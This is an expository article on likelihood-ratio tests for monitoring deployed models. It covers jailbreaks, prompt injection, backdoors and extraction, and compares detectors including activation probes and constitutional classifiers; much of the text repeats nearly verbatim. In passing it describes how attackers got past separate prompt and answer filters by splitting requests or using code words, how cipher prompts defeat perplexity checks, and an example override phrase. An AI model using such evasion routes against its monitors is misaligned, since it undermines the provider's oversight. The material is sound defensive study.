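# Likelihood-ratio tests for detecting attacks on deployed machine-learning models

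## What a monitor sees and what it must decide

A likelihood-ratio test is a statistical rule for choosing between two explanations of an observation by comparing how probable the observation is under each. Providers of machine-learning models face this kind of choice when they watch for attacks on a deployed model, which is one in live use, either built into a product or open to customers through a programming interface. Most people who send inputs to the model want what it offers, but a few want to break it, copy it or use it to harm someone else. The provider rarely knows which users are attackers. It must distinguish ordinary use from an attack using only monitoring signals, which are the numbers or vectors it records while the model runs.

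### The attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates attacks on a model's training from attacks on the finished model. A monitor of live traffic can catch only what reaches the finished model.

In an adversarial example, the attacker alters an input slightly so that the model misclassifies it, as when a car's vision system takes an altered stop sign for a speed-limit sign. In a jailbreak, a user's prompt gets a language model past its own restrictions, such as its refusal to help with weapons. Prompt injection exploits applications that put untrusted text in the same prompt as trusted instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the model will read for someone else, without ever interacting with the model directly. A backdoor trigger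 is a pattern, such as a square of white pixels in an image, that sets off behaviour the attacker chose, because someone tampered with the model during training. In model extraction, the attacker sends queries and uses the answers to infer the model's parameters or architecture.

Attacks differ in how much evidence a single input provides. A backdoor trigger has to be rare in ordinary inputs, or users would set it off by accident, so one input containing a known trigger is strong evidence of an attack. An extraction query can look ordinary, in which case only the number and pattern of such queries reveal the attacker.

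### Two hypotheses and two errors

The normal-operation hypothesis, H0, is that the signal comes from ordinary use and its values follow a distribution p0. The adversarial-operation hypothesis, H1, is that the signal comes from an attack and its values follow a distribution p1.

Take a chat service that gives every request a score from 0 to 1, higher for requests that look more like attacks. The staff collect a large sample of requests that they trust to be ordinary, sort the scores into five bins and write down the share in each bin. That histogram is their estimate of p0. A sample of known attack requests gives them p1 in the same way. With invented figures, the two might look like this:

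| Score | Share of ordinary requests (p0) | Share of attack requests (p1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 80% | 10% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 12% | 15% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 5% | 20% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 2% | 25% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 1% | 30% |

The histograms overlap, so no score shows for certain whether the model is under attack. A score of 0.7 falls in a bin that contains 2% of scores in ordinary use and 25% of scores under attack. The ratio of these probabilities, 12.5, is the likelihood ratio. When both distributions are known, no other quantity gives a better test.

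Suppose the service raises an alarm whenever the score exceeds a threshold. An alarm on an ordinary request is a false alarm, and an attack that raises no alarm is a miss. The false-alarm rate, α, is the probability of an alarm in normal operation. The detection rate, or power, is the probability of an alarm under attack, and the miss rate is 100% minus the detection rate. With the threshold at 0.8, the service has a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 30%. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 raises these rates to 3% and 55%, and lowering it to 0.4 raises them to 8% and 75%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold.

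Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary request, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that attacks tend to score lower than ordinary requests. For the chat service the area is about 0.90, but at a 1% false-alarm rate the same detector misses seven attacks in ten. The area can be high despite these misses because it averages over the whole curve, including thresholds that no service could use.

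A language model's refusals can serve as a crude detector of harmful requests. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that, on reworded prompts, the median refusal rate across models was 4.5% for harmless prompts (false alarms) and 32.1% for harmful ones (detections).

Both rates presuppose that somebody knows which requests were attacks. In live traffic nobody does, and what a provider can measure directly is the share of all traffic that it flags. If b is the base rate, the share of requests that are attacks, then

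flag rate = (1 − b) × false-alarm rate + b × detection rate.

When attacks are rare, the flag rate is close to α, so the figures that Anthropic's researchers have published for their jailbreak filters can be read as roughly α. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that refusals rose by 0.38% on 5,000 sampled conversations, or about 19 conversations. For the next version, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a flag rate of 0.05% in a trial on production traffic. The drop is an improvement only if both figures count the same thing, either conversations or single exchanges.

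### The signals

The signal that takes the least computation to obtain is the input itself, meaning the words of a prompt or the features of an image. Word counts detect blunt attacks, such as a demand to ignore all previous instructions, and make it easy to see why a prompt was suspicious, but they generalize poorly to unfamiliar prompts. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained several detectors on one pool of prompts and tested them on others. On a broad set of unfamiliar prompts, word counts reached an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.87 for a fine-tuned language model. However, on a set whose harmless prompts deliberately contained attack-like wording, word counts classified prompts better overall than any other method they tried.

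A provider can also measure how probable an input is under a language model, usually by its perplexity, which is high when each next word is hard to predict. Perplexity exposes automated attacks that produce odd strings of characters, but it does little against fluent ones. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested it on jailbreaks of six open models from the Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco families, all now old. Perplexity's AUROC was about 0.5, no better than guessing, on one group of hand-written jailbreaks, and between 0.01 and 0.03 on prompts written in cipher. The cipher prompts follow a fixed format with worked examples, which makes them more predictable than harmless text, so a detector that flags high perplexity misses nearly all of them. A detector built on p1/p0 could still use perplexity here, because it can treat low values as evidence of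 an attack.

Output confidence, the probability that the model gives to its own answer, can also shift in either direction under attack. Chen and colleagues relied on the observation that models tend to be less sure of the first token (the first word or word fragment) of an answer to a jailbreak. Against one automated attack method, this signal had an AUROC of 0.89 on the smaller Llama 2 model but 0.05 on the larger Vicuna model, where the jailbreaks usually produced higher confidence. So p1 depends on both the attack and the model, and a provider that changes models should expect to measure it again.

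Internal activations are the vectors that a neural network computes on the way from input to output. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind uses them to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the activations of a middle layer, turns them into a score, and a score above the threshold can trigger a countermeasure instead of the normal answer. The probe adds very little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. This work informed probes that now run in the public Gemini.

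Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, argues that activations reveal nothing about the user's intent, or anything else, that isn't already in the full input, because the model computes them from that input. Activations can still be useful, perhaps very useful, because a small classifier can learn easily from them. In one of Gao's tests, on high-stakes prompts, a monitor using only text features caught 38% of them at a threshold meant for 5% false alarms, and adding activations raised this to 64%. The text monitor was a simple lexical one, though, and a better text monitor might close part of the gap. The advantage can also vanish when the wording changes. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors*, activation monitors had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on prompts like those in their training data. On reworded prompts, one such monitor, Latent Guard, caught 23% of harmful requests, while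 the models' plain refusals caught 32% at the same false-alarm rate.

Reading the prompt and the answer together can also reveal attacks that separate checks miss. Attackers got past an earlier Anthropic system, which checked prompts and answers separately, by splitting a request into innocent-looking fragments or by having the model answer in code words. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two filters with one classifier that reads the answer alongside the prompt. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. The new rate is roughly half the old one, although two vulnerabilities are too few to estimate it precisely.

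These signals do little to detect an extraction attempt in which every query looks like a normal customer's. To detect one, the provider needs each account's query history, including how many queries it sent, how evenly they were spread over subjects, and how similar they were to one another. If the attacker divides the queries among many accounts, each account's history may still look normal.

### The unit of decision

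The chat service classified single requests. It could instead have classified each token of an answer, or whole conversations, accounts or weeks of traffic. The provider has to choose this unit before estimating anything, because p0, p1 and both error rates depend on it.

At a threshold of 0.8, 1% of ordinary requests set off an alarm. If the service flags a conversation when any of its ten requests sets off an alarm, and the requests behave independently, the false-alarm rate per conversation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. For a conversation with one attack and nine ordinary requests, the chance of an alarm is 1 − 0.70 × 0.99⁹, or about 36%, and some of those alarms come from the ordinary requests. Flagging conversations instead of single requests therefore moves the same detector's operating point from a 1% false-alarm rate and a 30% detection rate to 9.6% and 36%.

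Gao works out the same effect for a false-alarm rate of 5% per opportunity. With 5, 10 or 20 independent opportunities in a unit, the rate per unit becomes 22.6%, 40.1% or 64.2%. Real requests in one conversation are not independent, and without that assumption the per-request rate barely constrains the per-conversation rate. For ten requests at 5% each, the per-conversation rate could be anywhere from 5%, if the alarms always occur together, to 50%, if no two ever occur in the same conversation. More data on single requests would not narrow this range, so the provider has to measure the rate on whole conversations.

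Gao's experiment with AgentDojo, a test suite in which a software agent reads tool results that contain planted instructions, shows how much this can matter. Each case consisted of ten attempts by the agent at the same task. One activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 for single attempts. Gao set a threshold meant to limit alarms on harmless attempts to at most 5% of *cases*. At that threshold, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had carried out the planted instructions at least once. A harmless attempt is more likely to score high in a set of ten than in a single try, so the threshold had to be higher. The sample was small (Gao had required 40 such cases in advance), but the other monitors caught only one or two.

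Labels often cover a longer stretch of text than scores do, so the monitor's designer must decide how to combine the scores. In the training data of Cunningham and colleagues, people or models label a whole exchange as harmful or not, but the probe must score every token so that it can stop an answer halfway. They average the scores over a sliding window of tokens because otherwise a single outlier could get the whole exchange flagged. Kramár and colleagues found that the method of combining scores becomes critical with long inputs. Averaging over the entire input hides a short harmful passage, while one popular kind of weighted average flagged too many harmless long texts. The acceptable false-alarm rate may also depend on the unit being judged. *Constitutional Classifiers* set thresholds that allowed up to 5% false alarms on single-turn queries from a public collection of chats, but an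 increase of at most 0.5% on multi-turn ones.

For large units, H1 means that the unit contains some attacks. An account under H1 may still send mostly harmless requests, and a week of traffic under H1 is ordinary traffic with a small fraction of attacks. For a week of traffic, p1 is therefore very close to p0, even if the two are far apart for a single request.

### Attempts, successes and new customers

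"Attack" is still ambiguous. A high signal may come from an attempted attack, a successful one, or a harmless change in who uses the service. The simplest reading of H1 is that someone attempted an attack, whether or not it succeeded. Kramár and colleagues use this reading. Their probe classifies the prompt, so a request for help with a cyberattack counts as an attack even if the model would have refused.

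Gao's AgentDojo test used the stricter reading. Every agent had just read planted instructions, so an attack was always under way, and the label recorded whether the agent then obeyed. Of 82 cases, 75 contained at least one failed attempt, 38 contained at least one successful attempt, and 31 contained both. Here p0 describes failed attacks, so an alarm on one counts as a false alarm, though a security team would probably welcome it. I expect this test to be harder than telling attacks from ordinary use, since the same planted text can appear in both failed and successful attacks. We can infer little about error rates on one kind of test from error rates on the other.

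## What a monitor sees and what it must decide

A likelihood-ratio test is a statistical rule that chooses between two explanations of an observation by comparing how probable the observation is under each. Providers of machine-learning models face this kind of choice when they watch for attacks. A deployed model is one in live use, either inside a product or open to customers through a programming interface. Most people who send it inputs want the service it offers, but a few want to break it, copy it or use it against someone else. The provider rarely knows which users are attackers. It must decide whether it is seeing ordinary use or an attack using only monitoring signals, which are the numbers or vectors it records while the model runs.

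### The attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, separates attacks on a model's training from attacks on the finished model. A monitor of live traffic can catch only what reaches the finished model.

In an adversarial example, the attacker alters an input slightly so that the model misclassifies it, as when a car's vision system mistakes an altered stop sign for a speed-limit sign. A jailbreak is a user prompt that gets a language model past its restrictions, such as its refusal to help with weapons. Prompt injection exploits applications that paste untrusted text into the same prompt as trusted instructions. In its indirect form, the attacker has no direct contact with the model and plants instructions in a web page or document that the model will read on someone else's behalf. A backdoor trigger is a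 pattern, such as a square of white pixels in an image, that sets off behaviour the attacker built into the model by tampering with it during training. In model extraction, the attacker sends queries and uses the answers to work out the model's parameters or architecture.

Attacks leave very different traces. A backdoor trigger has to be rare in ordinary inputs, or users would activate it by accident, so a single input containing a known trigger is strong evidence of an attack. An extraction query can look ordinary, and only the number and pattern of such queries reveal the attack.

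### Two hypotheses and two errors

The normal-operation hypothesis, H0, is that the signal comes from ordinary use and its values follow a distribution p0. The adversarial-operation hypothesis, H1, is that the signal comes from an attack and its values follow a distribution p1.

Take a chat service that gives every request a score from 0 to 1, higher for requests that look more like attacks. The staff collect a large sample of requests that they trust to be ordinary, sort the scores into five bins and write down the share in each bin. That histogram is their estimate of p0. A sample of known attack requests gives them p1 in the same way. With invented figures, the two might look like this:

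| Score | Share of ordinary requests (p0) | Share of attack requests (p1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 80% | 10% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 12% | 15% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 5% | 20% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 2% | 25% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 1% | 30% |

The histograms overlap, so no score shows for certain whether an attack is under way. A score of 0.7 occurs in ordinary use, but its bin has a probability of 25% under attack and only 2% in ordinary use. The ratio of these probabilities, 12.5, is the likelihood ratio. If a provider knows both distributions, no other quantity gives a better test.

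Suppose the service raises an alarm whenever the score exceeds a threshold. The false-alarm rate, α, is the probability of an alarm in normal operation. The detection rate, or power, is the probability of an alarm under attack, and the miss rate is the probability of no alarm under attack. With a threshold of 0.8, the service has a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 30%. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 raises these rates to 3% and 55%, and lowering it to 0.4 raises them to 8% and 75%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold.

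Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary request, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that attacks tend to score lower than ordinary requests. The chat service's detector has an AUROC of about 0.90, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it misses seven attacks in ten. The AUROC can be high despite this because it averages over the whole curve, including thresholds that no service could use.

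A language model's own refusals can serve as a crude detector of harmful requests. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that, on reworded prompts, this detector had a median false-alarm rate of 0.045 and a median detection rate of 0.321. The typical model therefore refused about one harmless prompt in twenty and one harmful prompt in three.

Both rates presuppose that somebody knows which requests were attacks. In live traffic nobody does, and what a provider can measure directly is the share of all traffic that it flags. If b is the base rate, the share of requests that are attacks, then

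flag rate = (1 − b) × false-alarm rate + b × detection rate.

When attacks are rare, the flag rate is close to α, so the figures for Anthropic's jailbreak filters can be read as approximate values of α. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations, or about 19 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a flag rate of 0.05% for the next version in a trial on production traffic. The size of the improvement depends on whether both figures use the same unit, either conversations or single exchanges.

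### The signals

The signal that takes the least compute is the input itself, either the words of a prompt or the features of an image. Word counts catch blunt attacks, such as a demand to ignore all previous instructions, and make it easy to see why a prompt looked suspicious, but they often generalize poorly. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained several detectors on one pool of prompts and tested them on others. On a broad set of unfamiliar prompts, word counts reached an AUROC of 0.67, against 0.87 for a fine-tuned language model. Yet on a set whose harmless prompts deliberately contained attack-like wording, word counts gave the best overall classification of any method tested.

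A provider can also measure how probable the input is under a language model. The usual measure is perplexity, which is high when each word is hard to predict from the ones before it. Perplexity exposes automated attacks that produce unreadable strings of characters, but it does little against fluent attacks. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested it on jailbreaks of six older open models from the Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco families. Perplexity's AUROC was about 0.5, no better than guessing, on one group of hand-written jailbreaks, and between 0.01 and 0.03 on prompts written in cipher. The cipher prompts follow a fixed format with worked examples, which makes them more predictable than harmless text, so a detector that flags high perplexity misses nearly all of them. A detector built on p1/p0 could catch them because it can treat low perplexity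 as evidence of an attack.

Output confidence, the probability the model gives to its own answer, can also shift in either direction under attack. Chen and colleagues started from the observation that models tend to be less sure of the first token (the first word or word fragment) of an answer to a jailbreak. Against one automated attack method, this signal had an AUROC of 0.89 on the smaller Llama 2 model but 0.05 on the larger Vicuna model, where confidence was usually higher under attack. So p1 depends on the model as well as the attack, and a provider that swaps in a new model should expect to measure it again.

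Internal activations are the vectors that a neural network computes on the way from input to output. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind uses them to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe, a small classifier trained on the activations of a middle layer, turns them into a score, and a score above a threshold can trigger a countermeasure instead of the normal answer. This takes very little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. The findings informed probes that Google has deployed in the public version of Gemini.

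Gao (2026) argues in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a model's activations contain no information, about the user's intent or anything else, that is missing from the full input, because the model computes them from that input. Activations can still help a monitor, possibly a lot, by putting the information in a form from which a small classifier learns easily. In one of Gao's tests, a monitor using only text features caught 38% of high-stakes prompts at a threshold meant for 5% false alarms, and adding activations raised this to 64%. The text monitor was a simple lexical one, though, and a better text monitor might close part of the gap.

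Activation monitors can also lose their advantage over the model's own refusals when prompts are reworded. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour*, activation monitors had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on prompts like those in their training data. On reworded prompts, one of these monitors, Latent Guard, caught 23% of harmful requests, while the models' plain refusals caught 32% at the same false-alarm rate.

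A monitor can miss an attack if it checks the prompt and the answer separately. An earlier Anthropic system did this, and attackers got past it by splitting a request into innocent-looking fragments or by having the model answer in code words. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two filters with one classifier that reads the answer alongside the prompt. Testers trying to break the systems found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old one and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. The new rate is roughly half the old one, but the estimate is uncertain because it is based on only two vulnerabilities.

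These signals are of little use for detecting an extraction attempt in which every query looks like a normal customer's. To detect one, the provider needs each account's query history, which shows how many queries the account sent, how evenly they were spread over subjects, and how similar they were to one another. If the attacker divides the queries among many accounts, each account's history may look normal too.

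### The unit of decision

The chat service classified single requests, but it could instead have classified each token of an answer, or whole conversations, accounts or weeks of traffic. The provider has to choose this unit before estimating anything, because p0, p1 and both error rates depend on it.

A service could keep the threshold at 0.8, where 1% of ordinary requests set off an alarm, and flag a ten-request conversation if any of its requests does so. If the requests behave independently, the false-alarm rate per conversation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. A conversation with one attack and nine ordinary requests is flagged with probability 1 − 0.70 × 0.99⁹, or about 36%, though some of those alarms come from the harmless requests. Flagging conversations instead of single requests therefore moves the same detector's operating point from a 1% false-alarm rate and a 30% detection rate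 to 9.6% and 36%.

Gao calculates the same effect for a false-alarm rate of 5% per opportunity. The rate per unit rises to 22.6% with 5 independent opportunities in the unit, 40.1% with 10 and 64.2% with 20. Requests in one conversation are unlikely to be independent, and without independence the per-request rate sets only wide bounds on the per-conversation rate. For ten requests at 5% each, the per-conversation rate could be anywhere from 5%, if the false alarms always occur together, to 50%, if they never do. More data on single requests would not narrow this range, so the provider has to measure the rate on whole conversations.

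Gao's experiment with AgentDojo, a test suite in which a software agent reads tool results that contain planted instructions, shows how much this can matter. In each case, the agent attempted the same task ten times. One activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 for single attempts. Gao set its threshold so that no more than 5% of *cases* should produce an alarm on a harmless attempt. At that threshold, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had carried out the planted instructions at least once. Ten attempts give each case more chances to include a harmless attempt with a high score, so the threshold has to be higher. The sample was small (the plan had required 40 such cases), but the other monitors caught only one or two.

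Labels and scores often apply to different units of text, so someone has to decide how to convert between them. In the training data of Cunningham and colleagues, each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe must score every token so that it can stop an answer partway through. They average the scores over a sliding window of tokens, because otherwise a single token with an unusually high score could get the whole exchange flagged. Kramár and colleagues found that this step becomes critical with long inputs. Averaging can dilute a short harmful passage, and a probe that learned its own weights for the average flagged too many long harmless texts.

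The tolerable rate of false alarms may also differ between units. The thresholds in *Constitutional Classifiers* allowed up to 5% false alarms on single-turn queries from a public collection of chats, but an increase of at most 0.5% on multi-turn ones.

The hypotheses change when a monitor judges an account or a week of traffic instead of a single request. Under H1, the attack hypothesis, an account may send mostly harmless requests, and a week of traffic is ordinary except for a small fraction of attacks. The distribution of scores in that week differs only slightly from that of an ordinary week, even if individual attacks and harmless requests score very differently.

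### Attempts, successes and new customers

"Attack" is still ambiguous. A high signal may come from an attempted attack, a successful one, or a harmless change in who uses the service. The simplest reading of H1 is that someone attempted an attack, whether or not it succeeded. Kramár and colleagues use this reading. Their probe classifies the prompt, so a request for help with a cyberattack counts as an attack even if the model would have refused.

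Gao's AgentDojo test used a stricter definition, labeling an attempt as an attack only if the agent obeyed the planted instructions. Every agent had just read such instructions, so an attack was under way each time. Of 82 cases, 75 contained at least one attempt in which the agent did not obey, 38 contained at least one in which it did, and 31 contained both. Here p0 describes failed attacks, so an alarm on one counts as a false alarm, though a security team would probably be glad of it. This task is presumably harder than telling attacks from ordinary use, since the same planted text can appear in both failed and successful attacks. Error rates on one task are therefore weak evidence about error rates on the other.

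A change of customers fits neither hypothesis. Suppose a security consultancy signs up with the chat service, and its staff ask about malware in order to defend clients against it. Their requests look very much like attacks, so the scores rise although nobody is attacking. Because p0 has changed, a test that still relies on the old histogram will assign many of the new users to H1.

Akinrele and Gowda found that a detector can perform very badly when harmless prompts use the vocabulary of attacks. LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf filter, performed almost as well as their best detector on a standard benchmark. On the benchmark with harmless look-alikes, it caught 0.3% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate and none at 1%. The attacks also differed between the two benchmarks, so the look-alikes may not explain the whole drop. A provider that judges whole weeks of traffic has even more difficulty telling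 harmless use from attacks, because a new group of customers and a small number of attacks can raise the weekly average score by the same amount.

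## Why the likelihood ratio is the best test when both distributions are known

When the chat service flags a score bin, it catches that bin's share of attacks but also raises false alarms on that bin's share of ordinary requests. The top bin contains 30% of attacks and 1% of ordinary requests, the bin below it 25% and 2%, and the middle bin 20% and 5%. The likelihood ratios of the three bins are therefore 30, 12.5 and 4, and each ratio is the number of percentage points of detection gained per percentage point of false alarms. To catch the most attacks within a fixed limit on false alarms, the service should flag bins in descending order of likelihood ratio until it reaches the limit.

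With a budget of 3%, the service can flag the top two bins and catch 55% of attacks. A budget of 5% leaves 2 points over, too few to flag the whole middle bin. The service can use them to flag a random 40% of the requests in that bin, which raises detection to 55% + 0.4 × 20% = 63%.

In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), Neyman and Pearson proved that no test does better than the likelihood-ratio test when both distributions are known. They had earlier recommended likelihood-based tests only on intuitive grounds.

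### The lemma and its proof

A test gives each possible observation x a probability φ(x) of raising an alarm. This probability is 1 if x always raises an alarm, 0 if it never does, and between 0 and 1 if the test randomizes. The false-alarm rate is the average of φ under p0, and the detection rate is its average under p1.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma concerns any chosen false-alarm rate α between 0 and 1. There is always a threshold η and a probability γ for which the following test has a false-alarm rate of exactly α:

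- if p1(x) > η · p0(x), raise an alarm;
- if p1(x) = η · p0(x), raise an alarm with probability γ;
- if p1(x) < η · p0(x), raise no alarm.

No test with a false-alarm rate of α or less has a higher detection rate.

Neyman and Pearson assumed continuous signals and omitted the random step. Tabri (2026), in *A Partial-Matching Proof of the Neyman–Pearson Lemma*, includes it and shows how to calculate both constants. The threshold η is the smallest value that the likelihood ratio exceeds in at most a share α of ordinary traffic. Flagging ties with probability γ then brings the false-alarm rate up to exactly α. For the chat service at α = 5%, η is 4, because 3% of ordinary requests have a higher ratio and another 5% have a ratio of exactly 4. So γ = (5 − 3)/5 = 0.4, as before.

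Few security teams would want to decide at random whether to raise an alarm. They can skip the random step and accept a false-alarm rate of 3%, and the test is still the best one at that rate. When the score is finely graded, ties are usually too rare to matter.

The rule compares p1 with η · p0 instead of dividing p1 by p0, because p0 may be zero. Flagging an attack signal that never occurs in ordinary use causes no false alarms, so the test flags it however low the allowed false-alarm rate is.

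The proof takes a few lines. Let φ* be the likelihood-ratio test and φ any other test with a false-alarm rate of at most α. For every x,

(φ*(x) − φ(x)) · (p1(x) − η · p0(x)) ≥ 0.

Where the second factor is positive, φ* is 1, so the first factor cannot be negative. Where the second factor is negative, φ* is 0, so the first factor cannot be positive. Where the second factor is zero, so is the product. Adding up over all x (or integrating, for a continuous signal) gives

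detection rate of φ* − detection rate of φ ≥ η · (α − false-alarm rate of φ) ≥ 0.

Neyman and Pearson made the same comparison with regions, by setting aside everything that both tests flag. Suppose a rival test reaches the 5% false-alarm limit by flagging the whole middle bin, and catches 20% of attacks. Both tests flag 40% of that bin. Setting this aside leaves the top two bins for the likelihood-ratio test and the other 60% of the middle bin for the rival, and each adds 3 percentage points to its test's false-alarm rate. Every request in the top two bins has a ratio above 4, so they must contain more than 4 × 3% = 12% of attacks, and they contain 55%. The rival's remainder has a ratio of exactly 4, so it contains 12%.

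The proof in *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing* (2019) starts from the fact that a test's detection rate equals its false-alarm rate multiplied by the average likelihood ratio of the ordinary requests it flags. A test that flags the top two bins has a false-alarm rate of 3% and an average ratio of 18.3, so its detection rate is 3% × 18.3 = 55%. At a fixed false-alarm rate, a test can detect more attacks only by raising this average, so the best test flags the observations with the highest ratios.

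### A score that follows two bell curves

Now suppose the service has a continuous score s. In normal use it follows N(0,1), the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and under attack it follows N(2,1), the same curve moved up by 2. The two densities are proportional to exp(−s²/2) and exp(−(s − 2)²/2), so the log-likelihood ratio is

s²/2 − (s − 2)²/2 = 2s − 2.

The log-likelihood ratio is zero at s = 1, halfway between the two means, where the score is equally probable under both hypotheses. Each one-unit increase in the score multiplies the likelihood ratio by e², or about 7.4.

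The log-likelihood ratio exceeds ln η exactly when s exceeds 1 + ½ ln η, so the best test simply sets a threshold on the score. Aksoy, Bhattacharjee and Jung (2026), in *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations*, give the lowest possible miss rate for bell curves of this kind. With means 2 apart it is Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − 2), where Φ(z) is the probability that an N(0,1) variable falls below z. The results are:

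| False-alarm rate | Threshold on s | Likelihood ratio at the threshold | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 3.6 | 64% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 14 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 65 | 14% |

The area under the ROC curve is 0.92, about the same as for the chat service. By the lemma, no classifier using the same score could detect more attacks at the same false-positive rate.

The third column is the slope of the ROC curve, which shows how fast the detection rate rises with the false-alarm rate. Near a false-alarm rate of 1%, allowing another 0.1 percentage points of false alarms raises detection by about 1.4 points. Near 0.1%, allowing only another 0.01 points raises it by about 0.6. A provider that insists on very few false alarms therefore gives up a lot of detection for each false alarm it avoids.

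### Different scores, same test

The likelihood-ratio test uses the ratio only to rank observations. Any strictly increasing function of the ratio ranks them in the same order, so a test that uses such a function flags the same observations at each false-alarm rate and has the same ROC curve. In the example, s, 2s − 2 and exp(2s − 2) all give the same test.

Ranking requests by the probability that they are attacks gives the same order as ranking them by the likelihood ratio. If L is the likelihood ratio and b is the base rate of attacks, this probability is bL/(bL + 1 − b), which rises with L for every b between 0 and 1. A classifier that learned this probability perfectly from an equal mixture of attacks and ordinary requests would therefore rank live requests correctly, even if only one in a million were an attack. Its output would be far too high as a probability, but the service could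 correct for that by raising the threshold.

The best rule at a fixed false-alarm rate does not depend on how common each class is. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2018) use this property in *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* to classify posts from a censored Chinese microblog platform. If censors delete posts at random from one class, that class becomes rarer, which changes the rule that minimizes total errors but not the best rule at a fixed false-alarm rate. Similarly, an incomplete attack sample does not harm a monitor, provided that the missing attacks resemble the recorded ones.

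A score that ranks observations differently from the likelihood ratio generally detects fewer attacks at the same false-alarm rate, as perplexity did on the cipher prompts. Neyman and Pearson give a less obvious example, in which five readings come from a normal distribution with a known mean, and the standard deviation is twice as large under the alternative hypothesis. The likelihood ratio then rises with the sum of squared deviations from the known mean, whereas the sample variance uses deviations from the average of the five readings. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a test based on the sample variance misses the change 49% of the time, and the likelihood-ratio test misses it 42% of the time. If the standard deviation triples, the miss rates are 17% and 11%.

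### Combining signals

If two signals are independent both in normal use and under attack, the probability of seeing both values is the product of their separate probabilities in each case. The likelihood ratios therefore multiply, and their logarithms add. For two scores s and t that each behave like the one above, the combined log-likelihood ratio is (2s − 2) + (2t − 2), so the best test compares s + t with a threshold.

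The sum has a mean of 0 in normal use and 4 under attack, with a standard deviation of √2. The two means are thus 2.83 standard deviations apart, compared with 2 for a single score. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this raises detection from 37% to 69%. Simpler ways of using both scores do worse, even with their thresholds set to give the same false-alarm rate:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Detection at 1% false alarms |
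|---|---|
| One score is high (the other ignored) | 37% |
| Either score is high | 49% |
| Both scores are high | 58% |
| The sum is high | 69% |

The "either" rule misses attacks that raise both scores moderately, and the "both" rule misses attacks that make one score extreme but leave the other unremarkable.

Adding log-likelihood ratios also gives each signal the right weight. Suppose the second score is weaker, with a mean of only 1 under attack. Its log-likelihood ratio is t − ½, so the best test is a threshold on 2s + t, which catches 46% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A threshold on the plain sum s + t catches 42% at the same rate.

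All of this depends on independence. A text score and an activation score computed from the same prompt will often rise and fall together, even when the prompt is harmless. Xia and colleagues give the formula for correlated bell curves, in which the weights on the signals depend on the correlations as well as on the means. If s and t each have a mean of 2 under attack, and a correlation of ρ both in normal use and under attack, the correct log-likelihood ratio is

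(2s + 2t − 4)/(1 + ρ).

With a correlation of 0.8, adding the two log-likelihood ratios exaggerates the evidence by a factor of 1.8. The service would be counting one score twice if the correlation were 1.

The ranking is still correct in this example, because dividing by 1.8 doesn't change the order, but the threshold is wrong. A service that assumed independence and aimed for 1% false alarms would get 4.1%, and one that aimed for 0.1% would get 1.1%, more than ten times its target. Measuring the sum's false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic would reveal the error, and moving the threshold would fix it. Most of the extra detection would then disappear, because at a true false-alarm rate of 1% the two correlated scores detect 41% of attacks, only slightly more than one score alone.

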